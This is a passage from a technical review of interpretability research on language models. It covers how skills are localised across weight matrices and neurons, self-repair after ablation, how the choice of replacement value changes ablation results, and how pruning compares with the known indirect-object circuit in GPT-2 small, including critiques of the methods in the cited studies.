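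Bhandari and colleagues used these links to build two further networks, one of skills and one of matrices. Two skills are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same matrices, and two matrices are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same skills.

This method infers the location of a skill from datasets that each require several skills. If two skills always appeared in the same questions, the method would give them identical links to every matrix, even if the model used different matrices for them.

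### Groups that do not match human categories

Bhandari and colleagues used the Louvain method to find groups of closely connected skills or matrices. The method starts with each node in its own group, then moves nodes between groups as long as this increases the weight of connections inside groups relative to what chance would produce. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Because the result can vary between runs, they ran the method 100 times on the network of matrices and combined the results.

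They compared the groups of skills with the four human categories using the adjusted Rand index:

index = (agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

Two groupings agree on a pair of skills if both put the pair together or both keep it apart. If they agree on 70% of pairs, and chance would produce 60%, the index is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. In all three models, with two pruning strategies and at every level of pruning, the index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, so the groups of skills matched the human categories about as well as random groups would.

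Each group of matrices had a distinct mixture of skills, so the groups were not random. But most matrices had strong connections outside their own group. Bhandari and colleagues measured this with the participation coefficient, which is 0 if all of a matrix's connections lie within one group and 0.75 if they are spread equally over four. Most matrices scored between 0.6 and 1. The researchers compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised areas depend heavily on one another.

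There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison with human categories. GPT-3.5's lists are estimates of what a question requires, and some of the 53 skills, such as echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound), make little sense for a model that only reads text. The high participation scores may also partly reflect how the researchers built the network, which was so dense that they had to thin it out before analysing it. Finally, each weight matrix in Llama 2 7B contains at least 16 million weights, so two skills could use the same matrix without sharing a neuron.

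### What a fine-tuning test can show

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether their groups of matrices were useful for training. They matched each group to datasets that required a similar mixture of skills, then fine-tuned the models on those datasets by training either only the matched group, the same number of other matrices, or all the matrices.

Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the matched group changed the weights the most but did not clearly improve accuracy over the random choice. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge in the models is distributed.

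The random sets were fairly similar to the matched ones. If a matched group contained a layer's query matrix, the random set contained a query matrix from one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may do much the same work, so a tie between the two could also mean that each skill occupies a broad region of the model.

The best place to train a skill may differ from the place where the model uses it. Suppose a model's layer 5 wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Fine-tuning could correct layer 5, but it could also make layer 9 replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" whenever the question is about capitals. If training layer 9 worked, that would not show that the original answer came from there. *LACUNA* cites earlier research which similarly found that success at editing or unlearning knowledge did not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods had picked out.

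Fine-tuning can also succeed with almost any set of weights. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained small random selections of the weights in OPT models. These are the average scores of OPT 13B on 11 language tasks:

| Share of weights trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 75.82 |
| Random 0.1% | 75.83 |
| Random 0.001% | 75.15 |

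It is implausible that a random thousandth of the weights contains all 11 skills. A pretrained model is flexible enough that small changes in many places can produce the desired behaviour, so a tie between matched and random matrices is weak evidence about where a skill is used. Xu and Zhang also found that smaller selections needed much larger learning rates (larger steps in training). Bhandari and colleagues used the same rate throughout, which may have put both partial methods at a disadvantage against training all the weights.

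Circuit components can tie with random ones even when the right components exist. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on several tasks while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. They trained either 800 components from the circuit for the task or 800 random ones with the same balance of attention and MLP parts. Training the circuit had no substantial advantage, as in the test by Bhandari and colleagues.

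However, Chen and colleagues found that circuits changed during ordinary fine-tuning, especially in attention. So they fine-tuned a copy of the model, found the circuit for arithmetic in that copy, and used it to choose which components to train in the original. This gave a clear advantage on arithmetic and preserved the science answers better. The components that mattered for training therefore differed from those the original model was using.

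It would be more direct to prune a matched group of matrices and apply a specificity control.

The discussion section of the paper by Bhandari and colleagues states that "cognitive skills in LLMs are more rigidly localized within specialized cortical regions", which contradicts their main finding. This statement was probably meant to describe brains, since language models have no cortical regions and the next sentence contrasts the models with the human brain. The abstract listed by the NeurIPS conference for *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* makes the intended conclusion clear, since it recommends distributed learning over rigid modular approaches.

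### A map of neurons that does match human categories

A more recent study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite result. It examined 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, each domain relies on a different brain network. Grouping the tasks by how many important neurons they shared produced clusters that closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

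To find the important neurons, the researchers used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Each neuron's score was the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the model's preference for one answer over the other. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

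They then disabled the top neurons for one task by giving them their activations from the alternative prompt, and tested the model on the other tasks. These are the average drops in accuracy across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters:

| Source of the disabled neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
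| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results. Han and colleagues found that neuron overlap carried information beyond the similarity of the prompts, though shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since social tasks mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

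The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Bhandari and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole weight matrix | Single MLP neuron |
| Skills | 53 skills, assigned to questions by GPT-3.5 | 46 tasks, each assigned to one domain |
| Evidence of importance | Weights kept after pruning | Response to a change that alters the answer |
| Match with human categories | −0.05 to 0.08 | 0.78 |

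The size of the pruned unit probably matters. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers. A matrix from one of those layers would serve every domain, so a map of whole matrices could easily fail to show the separation between domains.

Their method also leaves out much of what the domains share. A neuron that helps the model read both prompts scores zero if it responds to them in the same way, however essential it is. Pruning has to keep such neurons, because the model can't do the task without them. A skill can therefore have specialised neurons and still depend on many shared ones, which would explain why pruning for one skill so often preserves part of another.

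The four domains are also broad, and they are kinds of processing more than bodies of knowledge. Han and colleagues did not test whether a model uses different neurons for facts about biology and facts about history. Even within a domain, the top neurons for two tasks were mostly different, so the match with human categories doesn't mean each domain has a single, fixed set of neurons.

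## How the remaining network reacts to a removal

Removing a component changes the input to every later component. The fall in accuracy recorded in a sensitivity map therefore reflects both the loss of that component and how the later ones respond. This would be true even if the removed component served only one skill.

The model's score for the correct next token helps separate the loss of a component's own contribution from the rest of the network's reaction. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to this score. Its total effect is how much the score changes when an experimenter removes the component and lets the rest of the model run. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The score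 could also fall by more than 0.5 if later components depended on the head's output.

### Disturbances that grow and disturbances that shrink

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, measured the response of later layers without removing anything. They ran a model normally, ran it again with random noise added to one layer's output, and compared the two runs at every later layer:

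relative error = ‖disturbed vector − normal vector‖ / ‖normal vector‖

The absorption coefficient of a layer is the relative error at the end of the model divided by the relative error where the noise entered, averaged over a set of texts. If the noise starts at 1% of the vector's length and ends at 0.4%, the coefficient is 0.4. A layer's coefficient describes only the layers after it. Values below 1 mean that those layers absorbed the noise, and values above 1 mean that they amplified it.

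Jing and colleagues first used 1% noise, to match the size of the changes that pruning causes. In Llama 2 7B, later layers mostly amplified noise added to early layers and absorbed noise added to middle and late ones. Layers a few positions apart could still have quite different coefficients, so depth was not the only factor.

With noise of 0.01%, the relative error grew with depth no matter where the noise entered. Jing and colleagues suggest that each layer responds almost linearly to a tiny change, so the effects multiply. If each of 20 layers enlarged a disturbance by 5%, it would grow to 2.7 times its original size. The nonlinear parts of the network, such as normalisation and the attention weights, can limit larger changes. A test with tiny disturbances can therefore predict that an error will grow when the network would absorb the effect of pruning. Gradient estimates of ablation scores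 have the same weakness.

Some of the absorption may occur without any correction, because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth and a disturbance that later layers passed on unchanged would become a smaller share of it. This cannot explain why the two noise levels gave opposite results, but rounding error might. The pruning experiments in the same paper used 16-bit numbers, which can be off by up to 0.05%, five times the smaller disturbance. If the noise tests used them too, some of the growth in the disturbance could be rounding error. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two patterns rules out numerical artifacts, but a constant amount of rounding error would also produce a smooth transition.

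The coefficient contains some information about real damage. When Jing and colleagues removed 70% of Llama 2 7B's weights with an existing method, perplexity was 30.6. Shifting some of the pruning from amplifying layers to absorbing ones lowered it to 23.2, while random shifts raised it to 36.7 on average. The same adjustment made almost no difference to Llama 2 13B.

All of these removals were unstructured, and deleting a whole layer is a much larger change. If a layer's input and output have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, they differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 32% of that length. A layer that absorbs noise of 1% may not absorb a change 30 times as large. Small changes can also do harm, as OLMo's layer 16 showed.

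Part of the response comes from the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer's update tends to reverse part of the previous layer's update. The cosine similarity between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2. When they doubled the earlier update in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the earlier update, the next layer's update could point in the same direction as the missing one, especially in early layers. Deleting a layer can therefore also remove the correction that would have followed, which is another reason the size of a layer's update poorly predicts the damage from deleting it.

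### The Hydra effect

Self-repair became widely known through *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The study used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact.

For each prompt, researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts. They then calculated how much each later attention layer and MLP contributed to the token that the intact model had ranked first, and compared these contributions with those in the normal run.

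After a removal, the remaining layers compensated in two ways. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the right token. Meanwhile, some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The amount restored was closely related to the amount lost. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the two accounted for 92% of the variation in the amount restored across prompts.

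Earlier researchers suggested that models learn to compensate for removed components because they are trained with dropout. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Compensation can make an importance map rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one attention head adds 1.0 to the right token's score, and later components restore 70% of this when the head is removed. Another head adds 0.4, and nothing restores it. Removing each head separately lowers the score by 0.3 and 0.4, so the smaller contributor looks more important. Removing several components together can expose the problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, removing a group of heads along with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

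### How complete and reliable the compensation is

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models and tested the models on general text. For many heads in later layers, the remaining components made up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so the correct token's score rose. An experimenter therefore can't correct a map of task-critical components by assuming that self-repair always restores a fixed share of the loss, such as 70%.

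Part of the repair comes from rescaling, which happens even if no head or MLP changes its output. Before the unembedding matrix, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining scores grow. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to raise the remaining scores by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling typically offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they regard the figure as a rough guide.

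Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that much of the remaining repair comes from opposition that was already there. They asked four models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons supplied more than half of the signal for the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their normal activation to the one they have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much 81 later neurons and other small components contributed to the right answer. Within this range, the contributions roughly followed a line:

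contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main neurons' signal, which is 1 normally, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the signal is reversed. The constants a and γ are specific to each component. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. If a is 1 and γ is −3, the component normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right answer. With the signal removed (λ = 0), it contributes 1, a gain of 3 for the model that doesn't require a dormant backup to switch on.

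The experiment covers only one task and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words related to truth or falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, so the causes of self-repair evidently differ between settings.

Compensation can also weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" in six Pythia models. They switched off heads that copy the right name and compared the models at the point where this removed 0.5 from the right name's lead over the wrong one. They divided the result as follows:

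remaining harm = removed contribution − released suppression − net change in other components − rescaling

The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. This is partly because some heads in the small model normally reduce the right name's lead by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the large one. These heads respond to the signal from the copying heads, so they suppress the name less once that signal is gone.

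When Gupta and colleagues switched off a random half of all heads, the remaining network also compensated less in larger models if the removed set included unusually many copying heads. More typical random sets showed no steady trend with model size. A head that looks unnecessary in a small model may therefore matter in a large one, even if both models use it in the same way. The larger Llama 2 models tolerated layer deletion better than the smaller ones, however, so this result doesn't mean that large models are fragile in general.

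### When deleting a layer raises accuracy

Overcompensation is one reason a removal can improve a model. Another, proposed in *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026), is that a layer that helps on familiar inputs does harm on unfamiliar ones. The paper uses TALE, an iterative removal method that stops when no further deletion improves accuracy.

One experiment used a 12-layer transformer that inferred straight lines, y = ax + b, from examples in its prompt. During training, a and b were always between −1 and 1. No deletion reduced the error on lines from this range. When a and b were between −2 and 2, deleting layer 11 reduced the average squared error from 0.041 to 0.034, but the same deletion raised the error on the training range from 0.000008 to 0.012, a nearly 1,500-fold increase.

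They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems:

| Fine-tuned model | Test | Full accuracy | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 87.5 | No deletion helped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MATH500 | 94.0 | No deletion helped |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 47.0 | 54.0 |
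| GPT-OSS 120B | BoolQ | 93.0 | 94.0 |

Versions fine-tuned on code gave similar results, with gains on MMLU subjects but none on code. The calibration questions always came from the task that the deletions were meant to improve, so the gains depended on how far that task differed from the model's training data, not from the calibration set.

It is less clear how unfamiliar the MMLU questions were. The paper's text describes the test as the full MMLU exam, but its table labels it MMLU mathematics, which the paper elsewhere treats as close to the training data.

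Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to changes in the distances between token vectors. Familiar inputs produce a characteristic set of distances at each layer, and later layers work best with vectors arranged this way. On unfamiliar inputs, some layers distort the arrangement, and deleting them brings the distances closer to normal. The helpful deletions do more than shrink vectors that have become too long. When the researchers trained the small model on values of a and b between 1 and 2 and tested it on values between −1 and 1, these deletions increased the distances.

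The same layer's effect can also vary greatly with the text. Layer 3 of the Llama model typically made vectors 1.2 times as long on MMLU mathematics questions but 8.5 times as long on questions about religion.

The causal evidence for this account is weaker. Deleting layer 23 raised accuracy on high school mathematics from 36.0% to 37.8%. Keeping the layer but adding a matrix that approximately reversed its effect gave 37.5%, while random matrices reduced accuracy to near chance. However, reversing a layer's effect is nearly the same as deleting the layer, so the two should give similar results whatever made the layer harmful. Deleting the layer also gained only about five correct answers out of 270 questions.

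If the account is right, a negative relevance score reflects a layer's effect on one kind of input. It does not mean the layer is useless or holds false information. Mistral's layer 23, for instance, hurt performance on mathematics but helped with programming. An experimenter who finds a negative score should test the layer on text like the model's training data before calling it unnecessary.

Luck can also produce negative scores. If deleting any one of 32 layers had no real effect, but each measured change had independent noise of 2 percentage points, the best deletion would still appear to improve accuracy by about 4 points on average. No deletion appeared to improve accuracy on MATH500, which is some evidence that the gains on other tests were not all luck.

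### Zeroing, averaging and bypassing

The network's reaction also depends on what replaces the missing output. Bypassing a layer, as in layer deletion, sets its update to zero. Setting the layer's whole output vector to zero is far more destructive, because it also erases the contributions of all earlier layers. Replacing the update with its average keeps the layer's constant contribution but removes its response to the text.

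An invented model that judges whether statements are true shows how this choice changes a map. Layer 5 adds 2 to one entry of the residual stream for true statements and 1 for false ones, and the model answers "true" if that entry is above 1.5. Layer 9 always adds 5 to another entry, and the model works only if that entry is above 3. Layer 12 adds nothing. Half the statements are true, so chance accuracy is 0.5:

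| Replacement | Relevance of layer 5 | Relevance of layer 9 | Relevance of layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output set to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer bypassed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Update replaced by its average | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only layer 5 distinguishes true statements from false ones, and only replacing a layer's output with its average identifies layer 5 alone. Bypassing layers also identifies layer 9, because the model depends on the constant that layer 9 supplies. That dependence matters to an engineer who plans to delete layer 9.

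Even layer 5 reacts differently to the two methods. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, the layer's normal value is 2 for a true statement (λ = 1) and 1 for a false statement (λ = −1). Replacing the value with the average, 1.5, gives λ = 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives λ = −3, a stronger signal for "false" than any real statement produces. An experimenter who zeroes the layer may think the signal is gone, when the signal for a true statement has been reversed and tripled.

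In Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been helping. Only the final normalisation could respond to the change, so its rescaling must have caused the increase. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that pruning for one task had to keep more components when it zeroed the others than when it replaced them with their averages. Zeroing can therefore make a task look more widely distributed than averaging does.

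Other replacements for a component's output include its output on a different input, as in the Hydra experiments, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a component and repeats its main zeroing experiments with averages. Comparing the two is also useful for a pruning map, because a component that matters when set to zero but not when set to its average is probably supplying a constant, and a fixed vector could replace it.

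## Pruning checked against a known circuit in GPT-2

In most of the experiments so far, the pruning map could not be checked against the right answer, because nobody knew beforehand which parts of the model the task depended on. This check is possible for one task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit the model uses to complete one kind of sentence and worked out what each head in it does. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) still uses this circuit to test whether a method preserves both a known mechanism and accuracy. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (October 2026) pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and compared the damage with the circuit.

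### The Mary and John task

Researchers call the task indirect object identification. A typical prompt first mentions that Mary and John visited a store, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary" (the indirect object) rather than "John" (the subject). The usual measure is the logit difference:

logit difference = score of "Mary" − score of "John"

A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). Zero means the two names are equally probable, and a negative value means the wrong name is more probable. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the right name scores higher, so random guessing would give 50%.

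Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so the baseline depends on the prompts and perhaps on the scoring.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The circuit carries this out with 26 heads in seven groups:

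| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
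| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers favour |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so the heads that normally produce the answer would look almost unnecessary in a pruning map. Four of the backup heads closely resemble name movers, but another attends more to "John" and copies that name instead.

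*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to the negative name movers, which suppress less once the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads and found that seven were already counteracting the name movers in the intact model, so "backup" may be a misleading name for some of them.

### Three ways to trace a head's effect

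Activation patching needs two similar sentences and, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save each head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence. Faumi and Sumanathilaka replaced the second "John" with an unrelated name, so that neither name was repeated.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but give one head its output from the original sentence.

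If the logit difference is 3 on the original sentence, 0 on the corrupted one and 1.2 after the replacement, the head has restored 40% of the preference for "Mary". Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted sentence into the original, tests whether the head is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this test can miss a head that has a backup.

They also explain that the corrupted sentence determines which heads the test detects. The test finds heads that respond to a repeated name if the corrupted sentence removes the repetition, and heads that carry the names themselves if it replaces both names but keeps the repetition.

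Activation patching does not show which later component passed the effect on. Path patching isolates one connection. To test whether an S-inhibition head influences where a name mover looks, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the original and corrupted sentences and save all the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original sentence with every head held at its original output, except the S-inhibition head, which gets its output from the corrupted sentence. The MLPs run normally.
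3. Record the query vector that the name mover would compute from this altered input.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the name mover's query vector to the recorded one, and measure the new logit difference.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards, starting with the heads that directly affect the output and then looking for the heads that affect those.

Direct logit attribution changes nothing in the model. It calculates each head's direct effect on the logit difference:

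contribution = (head output / s) · (u_Mary − u_John)

Here u is the unembedding vector for a name, and s is the number the model's final normalisation divides the residual stream by. A head that adds 2.0 to the score of "Mary" and 0.5 to the score of "John" contributes 1.5 to the difference between them.

This method misses indirect effects. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the four S-inhibition heads together contributed only 0.38 to a logit difference of 2.94. But when Wang and colleagues kept only the circuit's heads and then removed these four, the logit difference fell to 0.24, because the name movers no longer received information about which name to avoid.

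### Twelve pruned models

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, and did not retrain the models afterwards. They chose which to remove either at random or by smallest magnitude, measured as the norm of a head's query weights or a neuron's input weights.

They tested each model on 300 sentences and measured its perplexity on a collection of simple children's stories. The intact model had an accuracy of 94.8% and a perplexity of 11.5:

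| Removed | Accuracy at 30% | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 70% | Perplexity at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 51.4 | 45.7 | 47.9 | 23.4 |
| Random heads | 36.4 | 31.0 | 41.6 | 140.1 |
| Smallest neurons | 17.7 | 33.7 | 42.2 | 74.6 |
| Random neurons | 35.6 | 38.2 | 47.9 | 102.1 |

Removing the smallest heads destroyed the circuit. At 30% pruning, the circuit had lost ten of its 26 heads. At 50%, the name movers, negative name movers and backup heads contributed nothing, and the model performed close to chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this zeroing.

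Removing the smallest 30% of neurons left all 26 heads in place, but the model chose the wrong name in more than four sentences out of five, with an average logit difference of −2.48. The researchers call this inversion. Two name movers still copied names but attended mostly to the wrong one. One gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary", and the other gave 60% and 12%.

Removing more neurons brought accuracy back towards 50%, because the heads became less able to distinguish the names. Random head removal also produced a partial inversion, because it can remove the early heads that detect the repetition while leaving some name movers to copy the wrong name.

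Earlier results make this kind of failure plausible. Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads their outputs from sentences in which the two names had exchanged roles, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. They found that these heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. Removing these heads had left a logit difference near zero, so a strong preference for "John" requires more than a missing signal. Path patching of the inverted model supports this, showing that the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers lost 117% of its effect, which means the effect slightly reversed.

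### How much of the error comes from the circuit

Direct logit attribution shows that the reversed heads are only part of the problem. According to Faumi and Sumanathilaka, the contributions of all components add up to the full logit difference, so subtraction gives the contribution of everything outside the four groups they report:

| Source | Intact model | Inverted model |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
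| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| Everything else | +0.65 | −1.43 |
| Total | +2.94 | −2.48 |

More than half of the preference for "John" comes directly from other parts of the model, such as the MLPs and the remaining heads, so the surviving circuit does not produce the whole error itself. The name movers' output may still have caused some of these parts to favor "John".

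The contribution of the negative name movers changed sign and became positive, which favours "Mary", so these heads were helping, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat the change as further harm. This would happen because, as McDougall and colleagues explain, such heads lower the score of whichever earlier word the model is about to repeat. When the name movers favour "John", the negative name movers suppress it, which is their normal function.

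### Why a pruning map would blame the neurons

Removing the smallest 30% of neurons lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points, and removing the smallest 30% of heads lowered it by 43 points. The neurons are necessary, but heads detect the repetition, choose the name and copy it. Using the size of these drops to locate the ability would therefore be misleading, because it would place the ability mainly in the MLPs.

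The comparison is also uneven because a given share of GPT-2 small's neurons contains twice as many weights as the same share of its heads. Faumi and Sumanathilaka note that removing 30% of the neurons did more harm than removing 70% of the heads, and conclude that the type of component matters more than the amount removed. They say the neuron removal involved far fewer parameters, but based on the model's dimensions, it removed about 17 million weights, compared with about 20 million for the heads.

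The relevance score would not show the inversion, because it counts any accuracy below chance as chance. A model that reliably picks the wrong name therefore gets the same score as one that guesses. Eleven of the twelve removals score 1, and the other scores 0.97.

The first MLP may explain why the heads depend so heavily on the neurons. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out this MLP alone reversed the logit difference, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective embedding, the vector from which later heads read a word's identity. They found that subtracting the original embedding just after this MLP slightly improved the model's predictions. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that pruning the larger GPT-2 XL for the same task kept 5,851 of the first MLP's 6,400 neurons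 but removed several middle MLPs entirely.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose the smallest neurons across the whole model, so the first MLP could have lost far more than 30% of its neurons. They do not report how many neurons each layer lost. They found that activations at layer 1 were extremely unusual in the inverted model but much closer to normal in the model with 30% of its neurons removed at random, which fits damage early in the network. Restoring only the first MLP's neurons would test this explanation.

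### A second circuit, where the neurons do the work

Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the experiment on a task that relies more on MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) found that heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs use it to favour later years. When Hanna and colleagues ran everything outside this circuit on a prompt whose starting year ended in 01, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

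The intact model answered 94.0% of Faumi and Sumanathilaka's prompts correctly. These are the accuracies after pruning:

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 66.1 | 53.5 | 17.7 |
| Random heads | 49.9 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Smallest neurons | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random neurons | 33.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A map would again locate the task in the neurons, this time correctly. So at 30% removal the two tasks give similar maps, even though heads compute the choice in one and MLPs compute it in the other. Removing neurons can disable a computation inside the MLPs or corrupt the information that heads need, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these two effects.

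Even here, the removal gives little information about which neurons matter. Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron in one late MLP separately and found that most of the 3,072 had almost no effect. No single neuron performed the comparison, but the ten most important ones together approximated it.

The head-level results for this second circuit are less reliable than the accuracies. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list six heads in it, but only two appear in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues published. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also report identical path-patching results for the models with 30% and 50% of neurons removed at random, which is probably a copying error.

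### Weaknesses of the pruning study

The most serious problem is that the researchers contradict themselves about which neurons they removed. In the methods section, they write that they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights, but they attribute the inversion to the loss of the largest neurons, which they believe encode names and positions. If the methods section is right, this explanation is wrong. If the code removed the largest neurons, the experiment is a form of reverse pruning and provides little evidence about ordinary compression.

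The results don't settle whether magnitude-based removal took out the largest or the smallest neurons. At 30%, it did more damage to the task than random removal, as we might expect if the largest neurons were gone. But it did less damage to perplexity, as we would expect if the smallest were gone.

The comparison between magnitude-based and random removal has another flaw. Random removal took the same share from every layer, while magnitude-based removal could take most of one layer and spare others. Differences in their results may therefore come from which layers the removed parts were in, rather than from the parts' magnitude.

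All the results come from one small model and one random seed. The seed does not affect which neurons magnitude-based removal selects, and sampling error on 300 sentences is only about 3 percentage points near chance, so random variation cannot explain an accuracy of 17.7%. The random-removal results are less certain, because each comes from a single draw that may include or spare a few important heads.

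Faumi and Sumanathilaka are right that perplexity ranks the models misleadingly. The inverted model had lower perplexity (74.6) than the model missing 30% of its heads at random (140.1), although it did much worse on the task. But its perplexity had still risen more than sixfold, so an engineer would hardly consider it undamaged. Accuracy on this task also reveals the inversion, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe it as invisible to accuracy. The model scored 17.7% on a choice between two names, which is far below chance and indicates a systematic error, though a test of other abilities could miss it.

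### What pruning got right and wrong

Pruning correctly showed that the Mary and John task needs MLP neurons as well as attention heads. The circuit published by Wang and colleagues includes only heads, and they left every MLP running when they tested it. The 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference under those conditions, but they are not sufficient without the MLPs.

The circuit is an imperfect reference even for the heads. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the intact model's preference for "Mary". Some important heads must therefore be missing from the circuit.

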